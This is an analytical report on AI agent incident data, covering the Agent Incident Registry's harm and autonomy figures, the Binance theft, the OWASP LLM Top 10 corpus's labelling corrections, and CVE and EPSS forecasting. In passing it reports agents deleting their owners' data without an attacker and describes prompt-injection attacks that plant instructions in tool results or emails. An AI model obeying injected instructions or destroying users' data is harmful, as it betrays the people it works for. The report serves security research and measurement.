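Kumar and colleagues base their main results on the 336 records in which a generative system, such as a language model, took the action. Of these, 81 involved realized harm, or 24%. This share changes considerably with the choice of records:

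| Records included | Total | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole registry | 487 | 184 | 38% |
| Any agent that acted | 380 | 124 | 33% |
| Generative systems in any role | 441 | 140 | 32% |
| Generative agents that acted | 336 | 81 | 24% |
| The same, high-confidence records only | 314 | 70 | 22% |
| The same, without the largest source | 261 | 81 | 31% |
| The same, without the ten largest sources | 166 | 67 | 40% |

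The drop from 33% to 24% comes entirely from excluding 44 records about vehicles and other physical machines, 43 of which involved realized harm. It makes sense to exclude these records when studying office assistants or coding agents, but the drop doesn't measure how safe those products are.

The largest source is Embrace The Red, an independent security research site. It supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm, so removing it raises the share of records with realized harm to 31%. The ten largest sources supplied 170 records, slightly more than half, but only 14 of the 81 with realized harm. Removing all ten raises the share to 40%. These sources evidently publish far more demonstrations and advisories than accounts of damage.

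The difference between 24% and 40% shows how much a few publishers can affect the result. If one prolific researcher retired, or started writing about thefts instead of flaws, the registry's figures for the following year could change noticeably. The 40% figure is no more accurate than the 24% figure, because leaving out the most productive researchers does not make the remaining records representative.

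Ordinary margins of error understate this problem. If each record were an independent observation, the 95% interval around 24% would run from 20% to 29%. Kumar and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly chosen websites, keeping all the records from each site together, and the interval widened to between 15% and 38%. Even the wider interval covers only uncertainty within this collection and doesn't account for events that nobody disclosed.

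Uncertainty about causal role has a smaller effect. The curators marked 113 records as debatable on this point. Excluding them lowers the share for all agents that acted from 33% to 32%. Depending on how the debatable cases are resolved, the share could range from 27% to 42%.

### Autonomy and harm

The registry also appears to show that more autonomous agents do more damage. The curators sorted the 336 records into four groups by the most independent action the agent took during the event. Realized harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents.

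The disclosure classes explain most of the rise. Attacks in the wild and safety failures nearly always involve realized harm, and they make up a much larger share of the records for autonomous agents:

| Autonomy | Records | Attacks in the wild and safety failures | Realized harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Acts only after approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% |
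| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% |

The last two columns are almost the same. Among attacks in the wild and safety failures alone, harm occurred in six of seven records for assistants, both records for agents that needed approval, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous agents and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous ones. The share of records with harm does not rise steadily with autonomy, and the first two groups are tiny.

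Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every autonomy group had the same mix of disclosure classes. In the order of the table, the results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. The upward pattern disappears, though the 41% figure is based on very few records.

An agent that can delete files without asking may sometimes delete the wrong ones. But the registry cannot show whether autonomy increases risk, because an approval step that prevents an accident usually leaves no public record. Researchers may also prefer to test widely used assistants, which would fill that group with harmless demonstrations.

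The registry's website could lead readers to the wrong conclusion. It says regulators and insurers can see which events caused harm and "at which autonomy levels", although it also notes that the registry has no base rates for agents in use. An insurer who charged more for autonomous agents because of the 54% figure would be relying largely on differences in how events became public.

### Failures that safety tests leave out

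The records are more useful for finding failures that safety tests have missed, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, however rare it is.

Kumar and colleagues tried this with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might give an agent with 62 attacks and hides the attacker's instructions in a tool's response, so every test is an indirect prompt injection. The tests correspond to three of the registry's 12 types of products and components that can fail: enterprise assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

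None of the 1,054 tests covers a failure without an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete its owner's database while trying to fix something else. To test for such failures, designers would have to vary the task, permissions and system state, and check whether the agent could recover from a mistake.

The registry has 92 records of failures without an attacker, but a generative agent acted in only 38 of them, so the total overstates the registry's coverage of language-model agents. Of those 38 cases, 34 involved realized harm. The 92 also include all 44 of the registry's physical-machine records. The records are still useful examples for test designers, as long as they don't use the number of each kind to judge which tests matter most.

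### How reliable the labels are

One curator made or approved all the initial labels. A second person then checked every record but could see the existing labels. This kind of check is good for catching missing information and obvious mistakes, but it is a poor test of whether two people would independently choose the same label, because a reviewer can easily accept a plausible answer that is already there. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no measure of agreement. The omission matters because when the Commerce Department's inspectors had specialists score software flaws independently, the two scorers seldom agreed on every component.

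Many fields also lack information, although the Agent Incident Registry's home page describes each record as coded for what the agent could touch and whether a safeguard held. The field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records, and the sources for 390 of them do not show how the safeguards performed. The team deserves credit for writing "unknown" instead of guessing. But nobody can use the registry to find out whether approval prompts or filters work, especially since people rarely report the attacks that a safeguard stopped.

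The team searched in English. Some events from other countries reached the registry through English summaries in the AI Incident Database, and the team did not record the country or the language of the source. A low number of cases from Japan or Brazil could mean that few failures happened there or that English-language publications reported few of them.

Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest. They work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security for AI agents. Anaconda (2026) announced on 4 August, a month before the team froze the data, that it had bought Enkrypt AI, the security company whose site hosts the registry. A company in this business benefits when customers worry about agents. The paper does little to alarm them, since much of it explains why its figures do not measure risk, but the conflict could still affect small decisions about what to include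 and how to label it. Outsiders can check those decisions only if they have the data. A correction process independent of Anaconda was planned but not yet working when the team froze the records. On its website, Enkrypt AI promises an open licence but asks people to contact it before reusing the dataset.

### The Binance theft and the problem of causal role

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The theft is not among the 487 records because it happened after the registry's cut-off date. It is a good test of the coding scheme because an AI tool was involved, but public accounts don't make clear how.

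Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's report of 3 November:

- **June:** An engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his colleagues.
- **September:** A fake recruiter approached a second engineer and, after several interviews, sent him a coding test that contained malware.
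- **20 October:** The attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets.

The hackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

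Under the registry's scheme, some of the labels are straightforward and others are guesses:

| Field | Probable label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure class | In the wild | Criminals attacked a real company |
| Realized harm | Yes | Binance lost billions of dollars |
| First step | Malicious component | The attack began with a tampered developer tool |
| Type of product | Coding agent or enterprise assistant | Public accounts mention only an internal AI tool |
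| Causal role | Contested | Nobody has explained what the tool did |
| Autonomy | Unknown | The same reason |
| Safeguards | Unknown | Public accounts do not describe the tool's safeguards |

The causal role depends on what happened on 20 October. If the attackers had the tool run commands on other engineers' computers, the agent acted. If they exploited a flaw in the tool or stole credentials stored in it, the AI was the target. If they asked it how their targets' systems worked and then broke in themselves, people acted on its output. A curator would have to choose one of these roles and mark the choice as debatable.

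More information may come out. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reports that independent reviewers will examine Binance's findings, but that the company is withholding some technical details so that other attackers cannot use them. The withheld details could easily include those that would settle the causal role.

Journalists have offered several explanations of what AI had to do with the theft. On 30 October, Binance's *Security Incident Update* suggested that the cause was an engineer's compromised laptop. The same day, Sinkewicz's *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (2026) reported an expert's view that the theft was a sign of AI hacking to come. After Binance's fuller report, the headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*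 (2026) attributed the theft to employees using AI to write software.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives a narrower account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thinks the new element was the victim's own AI, which the attackers could use. The other steps, including the poisoned software, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission, needed no AI model.

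Segal's account fits the published sequence best, but it also raises a question about the "yes" for realized harm. The paper's definition requires only that a real party suffered a real consequence, and Binance certainly did. The registry's home page, however, requires the consequence to have happened "because of an AI agent". The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached his colleagues without the AI tool. If so, the theft perhaps wouldn't count as realized harm under the website's definition.

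These choices would barely affect the registry's percentages. Adding the theft to the whole registry would leave the share at 38%, and adding it to the generative agents that acted would leave that share at 24%. But an analyst using the records to total the money lost through AI agents' actions would have to include or exclude $6.3 billion based on one debatable label.

### How other databases record agent failures

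The AI Incident Database already lists the theft as Incident 1817. According to the database's *Cryptocurrency exchanges* page, the entry names Binance as a harmed party and the internal AI tool as an implicated system, and notes that nobody has disclosed how the attackers exploited the tool. It also lists North Korean hackers as deployers, although Binance had deployed the tool and the hackers exploited it. That label fits criminals who use their own AI to write phishing emails.

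The AI Incident Database also varies in how it classifies ordinary users. Its *AI agent system developers* page lists users of agents as the harmed party in two cases of deleted data and as the deployer in a third. Both labels can be accurate, since a person may set up an agent and then lose files to it. But a reader cannot tell from them whether the agent acted on its own, followed a bad instruction or obeyed an attacker.

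OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD monitor, describes a case a little like Binance's. Attackers got into the web company Vercel by compromising an AI tool from another company, Context.ai. The page gives the monitor's reasons for classifying the event as it did, which makes mistakes easier to spot. The monitor also has pages about successes, such as OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), which is about AI that protected Binance's customers. Anyone counting harmful events would therefore need to check each page's classification.

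Two other collections are AIAAIC, whose editors select incidents and controversies by hand, and AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, which concentrates on flaws and failure modes in AI systems. Kumar and colleagues compare their registry with the first three databases in this table, but not with AVID:

| Database | What an entry describes | Where entries come from | Information about how an agent failed |
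|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident | Public reports, mainly news | Optional fields for autonomy and causes |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard | News, gathered automatically | No required fields |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Public sources, selected by hand | No required fields |
| AVID | A flaw or failure mode | Reports and evaluations of AI systems | Depends on the report |
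| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | 17 channels, each record with a quotation | Required fields, often "unknown" |

The general databases cover many harms that the registry excludes, such as deepfake fraud, so their totals can't be compared with its 487 records. Their contents also overlap. Kumar and colleagues used existing incident databases as one of their channels, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker consists of records from the AI Incident Database with new labels.

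## The OWASP incident corpus: correcting counts for wrong labels

People checked each of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, and this manual checking limits how many records it can hold. A collection of several thousand needs software to sort it, and the software's mistakes distort the totals. Researchers can partly correct the totals if they measure how often the software makes those mistakes.

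OWASP, the software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten biggest risks for applications that use language models. The 2026 edition came out on 4 August. Previous editions had relied on the votes of security practitioners. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the vote with thousands of entries from public databases. Both are OWASP members who help lead the project that produces the list, but their analysis is not an official OWASP document. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the database entries.

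### Mostly flaws, not events

The corpus has 7,714 entries, of which 6,639 have a usable label. Of those, 6,297 come from three vulnerability databases: CVE, GitHub's advisory database and OSV, which covers open-source software. The other 342 come from AIAAIC, a hand-selected collection of AI harms and controversies.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that the new list drew on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". That description is misleading if an incident is an event that happened, because about 95% of the labelled entries come from databases of flaws. An entry like the one for curl would count as an incident, although nobody is known to have exploited that flaw. The corpus is therefore better evidence of which flaws people publish than of what goes wrong in practice.

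Many entries do not concern language models either. Lambros and Wilson searched the flaw databases for terms related to AI, and the searches also found software that merely mentions AI or machine learning. The models that labelled the corpus placed 2,394 entries outside all the categories. At least 2,052 of these must have come from the flaw databases, because only 342 labelled entries came from the harm database. Most of those 2,052 are probably ordinary advisories for software with some connection to AI, although the paper describes the 2,394 entries as real AI harms, such as mistaken facial recognition and discriminatory hiring tools.

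The corpus also covers every kind of application that uses a language model, not only agents. Lambros and Wilson tested their method on 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled, and it reproduced only 26% of that group's labels. The sample is small, but the result is a reason for caution about using the method's labels to count agent failures.

### Three language models and one reviewer

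Lambros and Wilson used 20 categories: the ten risks on the 2025 list, six new candidates, and four narrower risks that count towards a broader one. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read each entry separately and chose a category or "out of scope".

To measure the errors, one reviewer judged 1,200 entries. The reviewer chose a label for each entry from the text alone, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. Lambros and Wilson combined these judgements with 323 other checks by hand.

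They were looking for two numbers. Precision is the share of entries given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of entries deserving the label that receive it. Precision varied enormously:

| Category | Precision | Main difficulty |
|---|---:|---|
| Prompt injection | 93% | None reported |
| Supply chain | 93% | None reported |
| Bypassing safeguards with images, video or audio | 44% | Overlaps with misinformation and deliberate misuse |
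| Undoing a model's safeguards through further training | 33% | Only one check |
| Exposure of hidden instructions and other context | 31% | Often occurs together with prompt injection |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 13% | Confused with poisoned data |

The last category covers attacks on the numerical representations of text that some systems use to find relevant documents. Only about one in eight entries in this category was labeled correctly.

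These percentages depend on the judgement of one reviewer, who was also the project's author. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus about 75% of the time, but the reviewer overrode it in the final label in only 553 of the 1,200 cases (46%). So the reviewer seems to have accepted the models' answer in hundreds of cases after seeing it. The models may have noticed something the reviewer had missed, or the reviewer may have deferred too readily. A second, independent reviewer would have helped to show which. Lambros and Wilson call the lack of one the central limitation of their work.

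### The correction with invented numbers

A simple formula gives the approximate number of entries that deserve a label:

**true count ≈ observed count × precision ÷ recall**

Suppose a classifier labels 200 entries as vector and embedding weaknesses, with a precision of 13% and a recall of 50%. About 26 of the 200 labels are right. Those 26 are half of the entries that should have the label, so the collection contains about 52 such entries. The uncorrected count of 200 is nearly four times the corrected count.

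Low precision lowers the corrected count, and low recall raises it. If the classifier had found every true case but had a precision of 13%, the corrected count would be 26. If all 200 labels had been right but the classifier had missed half of the true cases, it would be 400. The corrected count is higher than the observed one only when recall is lower than precision.

Noise in a count is a reason to lower it, but Lambros and Wilson write in one passage that "low-precision entries get large upward corrections" because much of the observed count is noise. A later passage correctly describes a downward correction for categories with precision above 50%, but says that below 50% the correction is "larger than the reading itself". A correction for wrong labels can't remove more than the whole count, and at 13% precision it removes 87%. The final estimate could still exceed the observed count if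 recall is very low. The mistake may be only in the explanation, and because Lambros and Wilson have published their code and results, anyone can check which way each category moved.

The precision is an estimate, because reviewers check only a sample of the labels. The next table keeps the 200 labels and the 50% recall but varies the sample size. The middle column shows a 90% interval for the precision.

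| Labels checked | Plausible precision | Implied true cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30, of which 4 were right | 6–27% | 24–108 |
| 100, of which 13 were right | 8–20% | 32–80 |
| 1,000, of which 130 were right | 11–15% | 44–60 |

Low precision makes this problem worse. If 93 of 100 checked labels had been right, the plausible precision would range from 88% to 96%, and the implied number of cases from 352 to 384. The top of that range is only 9% above the bottom. With 13 of 100 right, the top is two and a half times the bottom.

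Uncertainty about recall adds to this. With precision fixed at 13%, a recall between 25% and 75% would put the number of cases between 35 and 104. Recall is harder to measure than precision because the reviewer has to look for missed cases among all the entries with other labels.

### The Bayesian version

Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate form of the same correction. It takes a range of possible values for each error rate and carries the uncertainty through to the final ranking:

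1. Before looking at the checks, the model assigns a probability to every possible value of precision and recall. This is the prior.
2. The checks change those probabilities. Values that fit the reviewer's judgements become more likely, and the result is the posterior.
3. The model combines the posterior with the observed counts to estimate how common each category really is. It allows for counts that vary more than they would by pure chance.
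4. A computer draws 16,000 sets of plausible values and ranks the categories in each set. The spread of a category's ranks gives its 90% interval.

The category for undoing safeguards through further training shows how this works with almost no evidence. The prior treated every precision from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and the reviewer checked only one label. That label was evidently wrong, because the resulting estimate was 33% and a right label would have given 67%. The interval is wide, from 3% to 78%, because it rests on a single label.

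A prior can also have a large effect on the result. None of the 323 precision checks covered an AIAAIC entry, so the model gives every precision equal probability for those entries, with an average of 50%. For 16 of the 20 categories, nobody had directly measured recall on AIAAIC entries, so the model uses a prior of about 1%. Under the simple formula, one label with 50% precision and 1% recall implies 50 true cases. The prior's 90% range runs from about 0.05% to 3%, so the same label could imply anywhere from 17 to 1,000 cases. Lambros and Wilson call the assumption conservative, but it could let a few news stories count for as much as hundreds of advisories.

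### Weak agreement with the experts

The expert ranking comes from a survey of about 29 practitioners. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) refers to the judgement of "hundreds of practitioners". OWASP says hundreds of experts contributed to the new edition, but far fewer answered the survey.

Lambros and Wilson compared the two rankings with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They used a version that penalises large differences in rank more than small ones, and left out three categories that they could not measure properly. The result was 0.20, with a 90% interval from -0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree moderately or no better than chance.

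Five categories differed the most:

| Category | Expert rank (90% interval) | Data rank (90% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Planting false information in an agent's memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Deliberate misuse of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

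Prompt injection ranks twelfth in the data, but they are compatible with any rank from fourth to eighteenth. The experts ranked it first, which is still outside that range.

Almost no entries in the corpus describe memory poisoning or attacks on tool connections, two threats that are especially relevant to agents. Lambros and Wilson think these threats are too new to be well covered in the public databases yet. That is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the databases alone, because there would also be few entries if these attacks rarely happened.

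The comparison had a limited effect on the final ranking. Lambros and Wilson describe a blend that gives the vote 75% of the weight and the data 25%. Vector and embedding weaknesses, the category with the worst precision, was one of three ranked by the vote alone, so its corrected count did not determine its position. Prompt injection remained first in the published list, and misinformation moved up from ninth place in 2025 to seventh.

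### Why prompt injection came twelfth

Lambros and Wilson argue that developers know about prompt injection and defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed and become public. The official list makes the same argument: "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). Invicti reports that the list's authors call this a "defense effect", and Invicti concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

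A direct test would require counts of attempted attacks and of those the defences stopped, which Lambros and Wilson don't have. Their argument is also hard to apply to this corpus, because most of its entries describe flaws, and an advisory about a flaw requires only a demonstration that an attack could work. For the argument to hold here, defences would have to stop researchers as well as criminals.

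They have not done so. Willison describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025 on tools vulnerable to prompt injection, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, quotes OWASP's own Ariel Fogel calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. The headline of Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), a report on another OWASP publication, is hard to reconcile with prompt injection's twelfth place. But that report concerns agents, and prompt injection could be the leading problem for agents without being the leading one for all applications.

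These demonstrations make it unlikely that a shortage of working attacks explains the low count. They do not show that criminals often succeed, since a company might prevent serious theft by limiting what its agent can do, even if researchers can still fool the model.

The rival explanation is that the databases miss many prompt injections or describe them as something else. Lambros supports part of this explanation in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026). He argues that the public record undercounts prompt injection because it was built to count something else, and a prompt injection often has no version number, no patch and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken. He also warns that a model following a malicious instruction can give a fluent, confident answer, which monitoring software treats as normal. Some real attacks may therefore go unnoticed.

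Other cases are missing because vendors did not disclose them. For example, a search of the flaw databases would not have found Guan's attacks on the three coding agents. The CVE rules also discourage separate records for each way around an imperfect filter, so many of these bypasses are probably missing too.

Other injections reach the databases under older labels. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that 65.9% of the flaws it studied fell under four conventional CWE labels, covering code, command, database query and general injection. It concluded that these flaws are more than conventional injection bugs in projects that use language models. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub advisories for software packages focused on language models and found that the most common labels were code injection (24 occurrences),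 command injection (22) and unsafe loading of stored data (22). Some analysts may choose the injection labels deliberately, since prompt injection can be seen as a modern form of the classic injection flaws, as *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) argues.

Lambros and Wilson had models read the text of each entry and choose from OWASP's categories, so an older CWE label alone does not prove that they missed a case. But the wording of an entry can also lead a model to miss one. For example, EchoLeak's record omits the email that carried the instructions, so a model could reasonably label it sensitive information disclosure, which ranks near the top of both lists.

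The correction for recall might not recover such cases. It depends on the reviewer recognising prompt injections that the models missed, but the reviewer read the same short texts. If a text does not mention an injected instruction, the reviewer will probably agree with the models' label, and the measured recall will be higher than the true recall.

The evidence is therefore stronger for incomplete records and unclear descriptions than for a defence effect, though both could contribute. Researchers could learn more by reading the full advisories and patches for a random sample of entries from the other categories and counting how many attacks began with a prompt injection. This is harder than it should be because the published corpus uses its own identifiers instead of CVE or GitHub numbers, and 497 of the labelled entries have no text.

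### What correction cannot repair

A correction for precision and recall applies only to the entries in the collection. In the invented example, the classifier found half of the 52 true cases in the collection. If researchers and vendors had kept another 500 cases private, the formula would still give 52, because the 50% recall is the share of true cases in the collection that got the label.

Overlapping categories cause a different problem, because the correction assumes that each entry has one right label. Lambros and Wilson give the example of a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation. It could belong in any of three categories, because it is misleading, someone made it as a weapon, and it works through images. A second reviewer might choose a different category, which would change the measured precision of all three even though the entries stayed the same. Letting each entry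 have several labels would help, but the category totals would then add up to more than the number of entries.

The overlap does not fully explain the high count for deliberate misuse. Lambros and Wilson attribute its 863 entries to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. If 863 is the number of labelled entries, at least 521 must come from the flaw databases, which consist mostly of technical advisories. Some of those entries may be mislabelled.

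The paper is also inconsistent about "out of scope". It first describes three models that could label entries "out of scope" and did so for 2,394 of them. It later says the 2026 classifier never uses that label and puts every entry into a category, including the roughly 38% of the reviewer's sample that belongs in none. The most likely explanation is that there are two sets of labels. The published files store the main labels separately from the three models' votes, and the paper later tests the same three models as alternatives to the 2026 classifier.

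If the main labels never include "out of scope", the formula cannot estimate how many entries belong there, because the observed count and the recall are both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. Precision checks can still show roughly how many irrelevant entries ended up in each category, but only if the checked sample resembles the rest. The AIAAIC entries had no such checks.

Lambros and Wilson argue that wrong labels affect the size of the categories more than their order. The classifier's ranking closely matched the ranking from the reviewer's labels (correlation 0.918, where 1 means identical order). They also tested four other language models, under rules fixed in advance. None produced a clearly better ranking, although one recognised 49% of the out-of-scope entries and the 2026 classifier recognised none. They conclude that the expert ranking is robust, but the test compared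 machine labels with one reviewer's labels, and its result could not have changed the experts' votes. All four models also date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones might do better.

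## What a record needs before it can support forecasts

Correcting wrong labels improves a count of what a collection already contains. A forecast has to reach beyond the collection, to events that have not happened yet and often to events that nobody will publish. A request for "a forecast of agent incidents" could mean any of three things:

| Forecast | Who might want it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
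| How many records will appear | A database manager deciding how many analysts to hire | A dated history of past records, and some knowledge of publishers' plans |
| How many incidents will occur | A regulator or an insurer | Dates of events, a stable definition, the expected amount of agent use, and the share of incidents that become public |
| How likely one deployment is to suffer an incident | A company about to give an agent access to its customer records | The same information for each type of agent and set of permissions, including deployments where nothing went wrong |

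A forecaster can predict the first number accurately without knowing anything about the other two. NIST needed to predict how many submissions it would receive so that it could staff its vulnerability database, and for that it didn't need to know how dangerous the flaws were.

### Why a rising count can hide a falling rate

The number of records depends on three quantities multiplied together:

**records = exposure × incident rate × share detected and published**

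Exposure here means the amount of agent use. The last term covers two steps, because somebody has to notice an incident before anybody can publish it. An invented example shows how the terms can move in different directions:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 30 million |
| Incidents per million runs | 20 | 10 |
| Incidents | 200 | 300 |
| Share detected and published | 10% | 20% |
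| Records | 20 | 60 |

The number of records tripled and the number of incidents rose by half, although each run became half as likely to go wrong. A newspaper could accurately report any one of these changes, and readers would get a very different idea of whether agents were getting safer depending on which it chose.

The records alone are not enough to work out how the incident rate changed. A rise from 20 to 60 would also fit a rate that tripled while use and publicity stayed the same. Adding the number of runs would not solve the problem, because there are two records per million runs in both years and the rate would seem unchanged. An analyst can tell that the rate halved only by also knowing that the published share doubled.

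The third forecast needs still more detail. At ten incidents per million runs, a company that runs a typical agent 50,000 times a year should expect half an incident, or roughly a 40% chance of at least one. But if only a tenth of all runs involve permission to delete data, and every incident comes from those runs, the rate is 100 per million for agents with that permission and zero for the others. The same company should then expect five incidents a year if its agent can delete data and none if it can't, so an estimate based on the average would be wrong either way.

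### What the surge in CVE records measured

CVE publication in 2026 shows that a count can rise sharply for reasons other than greater danger. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another counting site, CVE.ICU, gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with help from AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

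Changes in how CVE numbers are issued also contributed, especially early in the year. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compares January to April with the same months of 2025. GitHub's output as a CNA rose from 785 records to 4,313, partly because it was numbering old advisories that had never had CVE numbers. The output of VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that no other CNA has claimed, rose from 26 to 837. Counts also depend on policies about what gets a number. *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026) describes how the Linux kernel team, the third-largest publisher of CVE records in 2025, assigns numbers on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug", knowing that some will turn out not to be.

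Exploitation grew more slowly than the number of published flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 45% more CVE records in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws newly known to be exploited. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new records fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025. That number should have grown if most of the extra records described flaws that attackers wanted. Flaws that researchers found with AI were no more attractive to attackers, who exploited 14 of 1,061 (1.3%).

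The ratio was still about 1.4% in November, but a constant share of a fast-growing total means more exploited flaws. Cornelißen reports 1,363 exploited flaws for the year so far, while VulnCheck (2026) added 884 to its catalogue in all of 2025. Google uses a much narrower count but also found an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. Per month, exploitation rose by about two-thirds on Google's figures and somewhat over three-quarters on VulnCheck's, if VulnCheck counted both years the same way. Publication of new CVE records rose to about 2.4 times its earlier pace, so using it to measure danger would have exaggerated a real increase.

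Analysts disagree about whether the two counts belong in one ratio. The website Zero Day Clock does not calculate the ratio, on the grounds that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raised the number of records but not the number of exploited flaws in catalogues. Garrity's data suggest that the numbering of flaws affects both counts. The rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 closely follows a decision by three companies to number many more flaws in WordPress plugins. Attackers may have been using such flaws for years, but a flaw without a CVE number cannot appear in a list of exploited CVEs.

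The same caution applies to agents. The Linux developer gregkh posted figures showing 495 CVE records for OpenClaw, the open-source agent, in the first half of 2026, compared with 284 for Apple. He took the high number as a sign of responsibility. A vendor that fixes flaws in its hosted agent without disclosing them could have no CVE records.

### How FIRST's forecasts have done

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts the number of new CVE records each year. According to Computer Weekly, the top of FIRST's forecast range for 2025 was 50,000. CVE.ICU's total for the year was just below that.

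Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. In mid-November, with seven weeks left in the year, the count was more than 60% above the median. To stay inside the interval, it could grow by no more than about 360 to 420 records a day, depending on whose count you use. It grew by about 346 a day in August, but seems to have grown by more than 500 a day since mid-September.

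Later forecasts had more data but were still too low. In May, Gamblin projected 65,632 for the year, and the total passed that by 18 September. Greig reported at the end of September that experts expected 96,000, and CVE.ICU had counted more than that by 14 November. FIRST did acknowledge how uncertain its forecast was, but the top of its range was nearly four times the bottom, which is too wide to be much help to someone hiring analysts.

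These forecasts are harder to judge than they should be because sources disagree on both the predicted and actual counts. Gamblin gives FIRST's February forecast as 43,757, not 59,427, and concludes that the first four months were 46% over. If the higher figure is right and the monthly pattern is the same, they were only about 8% over. For January, Gamblin counts 4,283 records and Google counts 5,045. Forecasters need to state in advance which file, date field and day's copy they will use to score the forecast. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks its series down by the organisations that report flaws, so a forecaster could predict each large organisation's count separately instead of extrapolating the total.

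### Why EPSS can be tested

EPSS, the scoring system that predicts attacks on known flaws, comes closest to the third kind of forecast. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a test of the version released on 15 June 2026. It scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the previous version on the same data, where guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. These are the developer's own figures from a single day. They measure how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, not whether its probabilities are accurate. Testing that would involve checking, for example, whether attackers exploited about 7% of the flaws given a 7% chance. Empirical Security says the accuracy of the probabilities also improved, but gives no figure.

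Data on which flaws exist and which are exploited make such tests possible. EPSS scores every published CVE, more than 318,000 of them, so its developers can compare exploited flaws with the great majority that nobody attacks. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions evidence of about 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month.

An equivalent for agents would need a list of deployments, including uneventful ones, and regular updates on which ones had incidents. Existing collections include only failures. Suppose 80% of recorded deletions involved agents with broad permissions. That could mean broad permissions are dangerous, or that 80% of all agents have them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their registry cannot settle such questions.

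EPSS would also need adapting before a company could use it this way, because it predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere, not whether they will attack a particular customer.

### What aviation learned from voluntary reports

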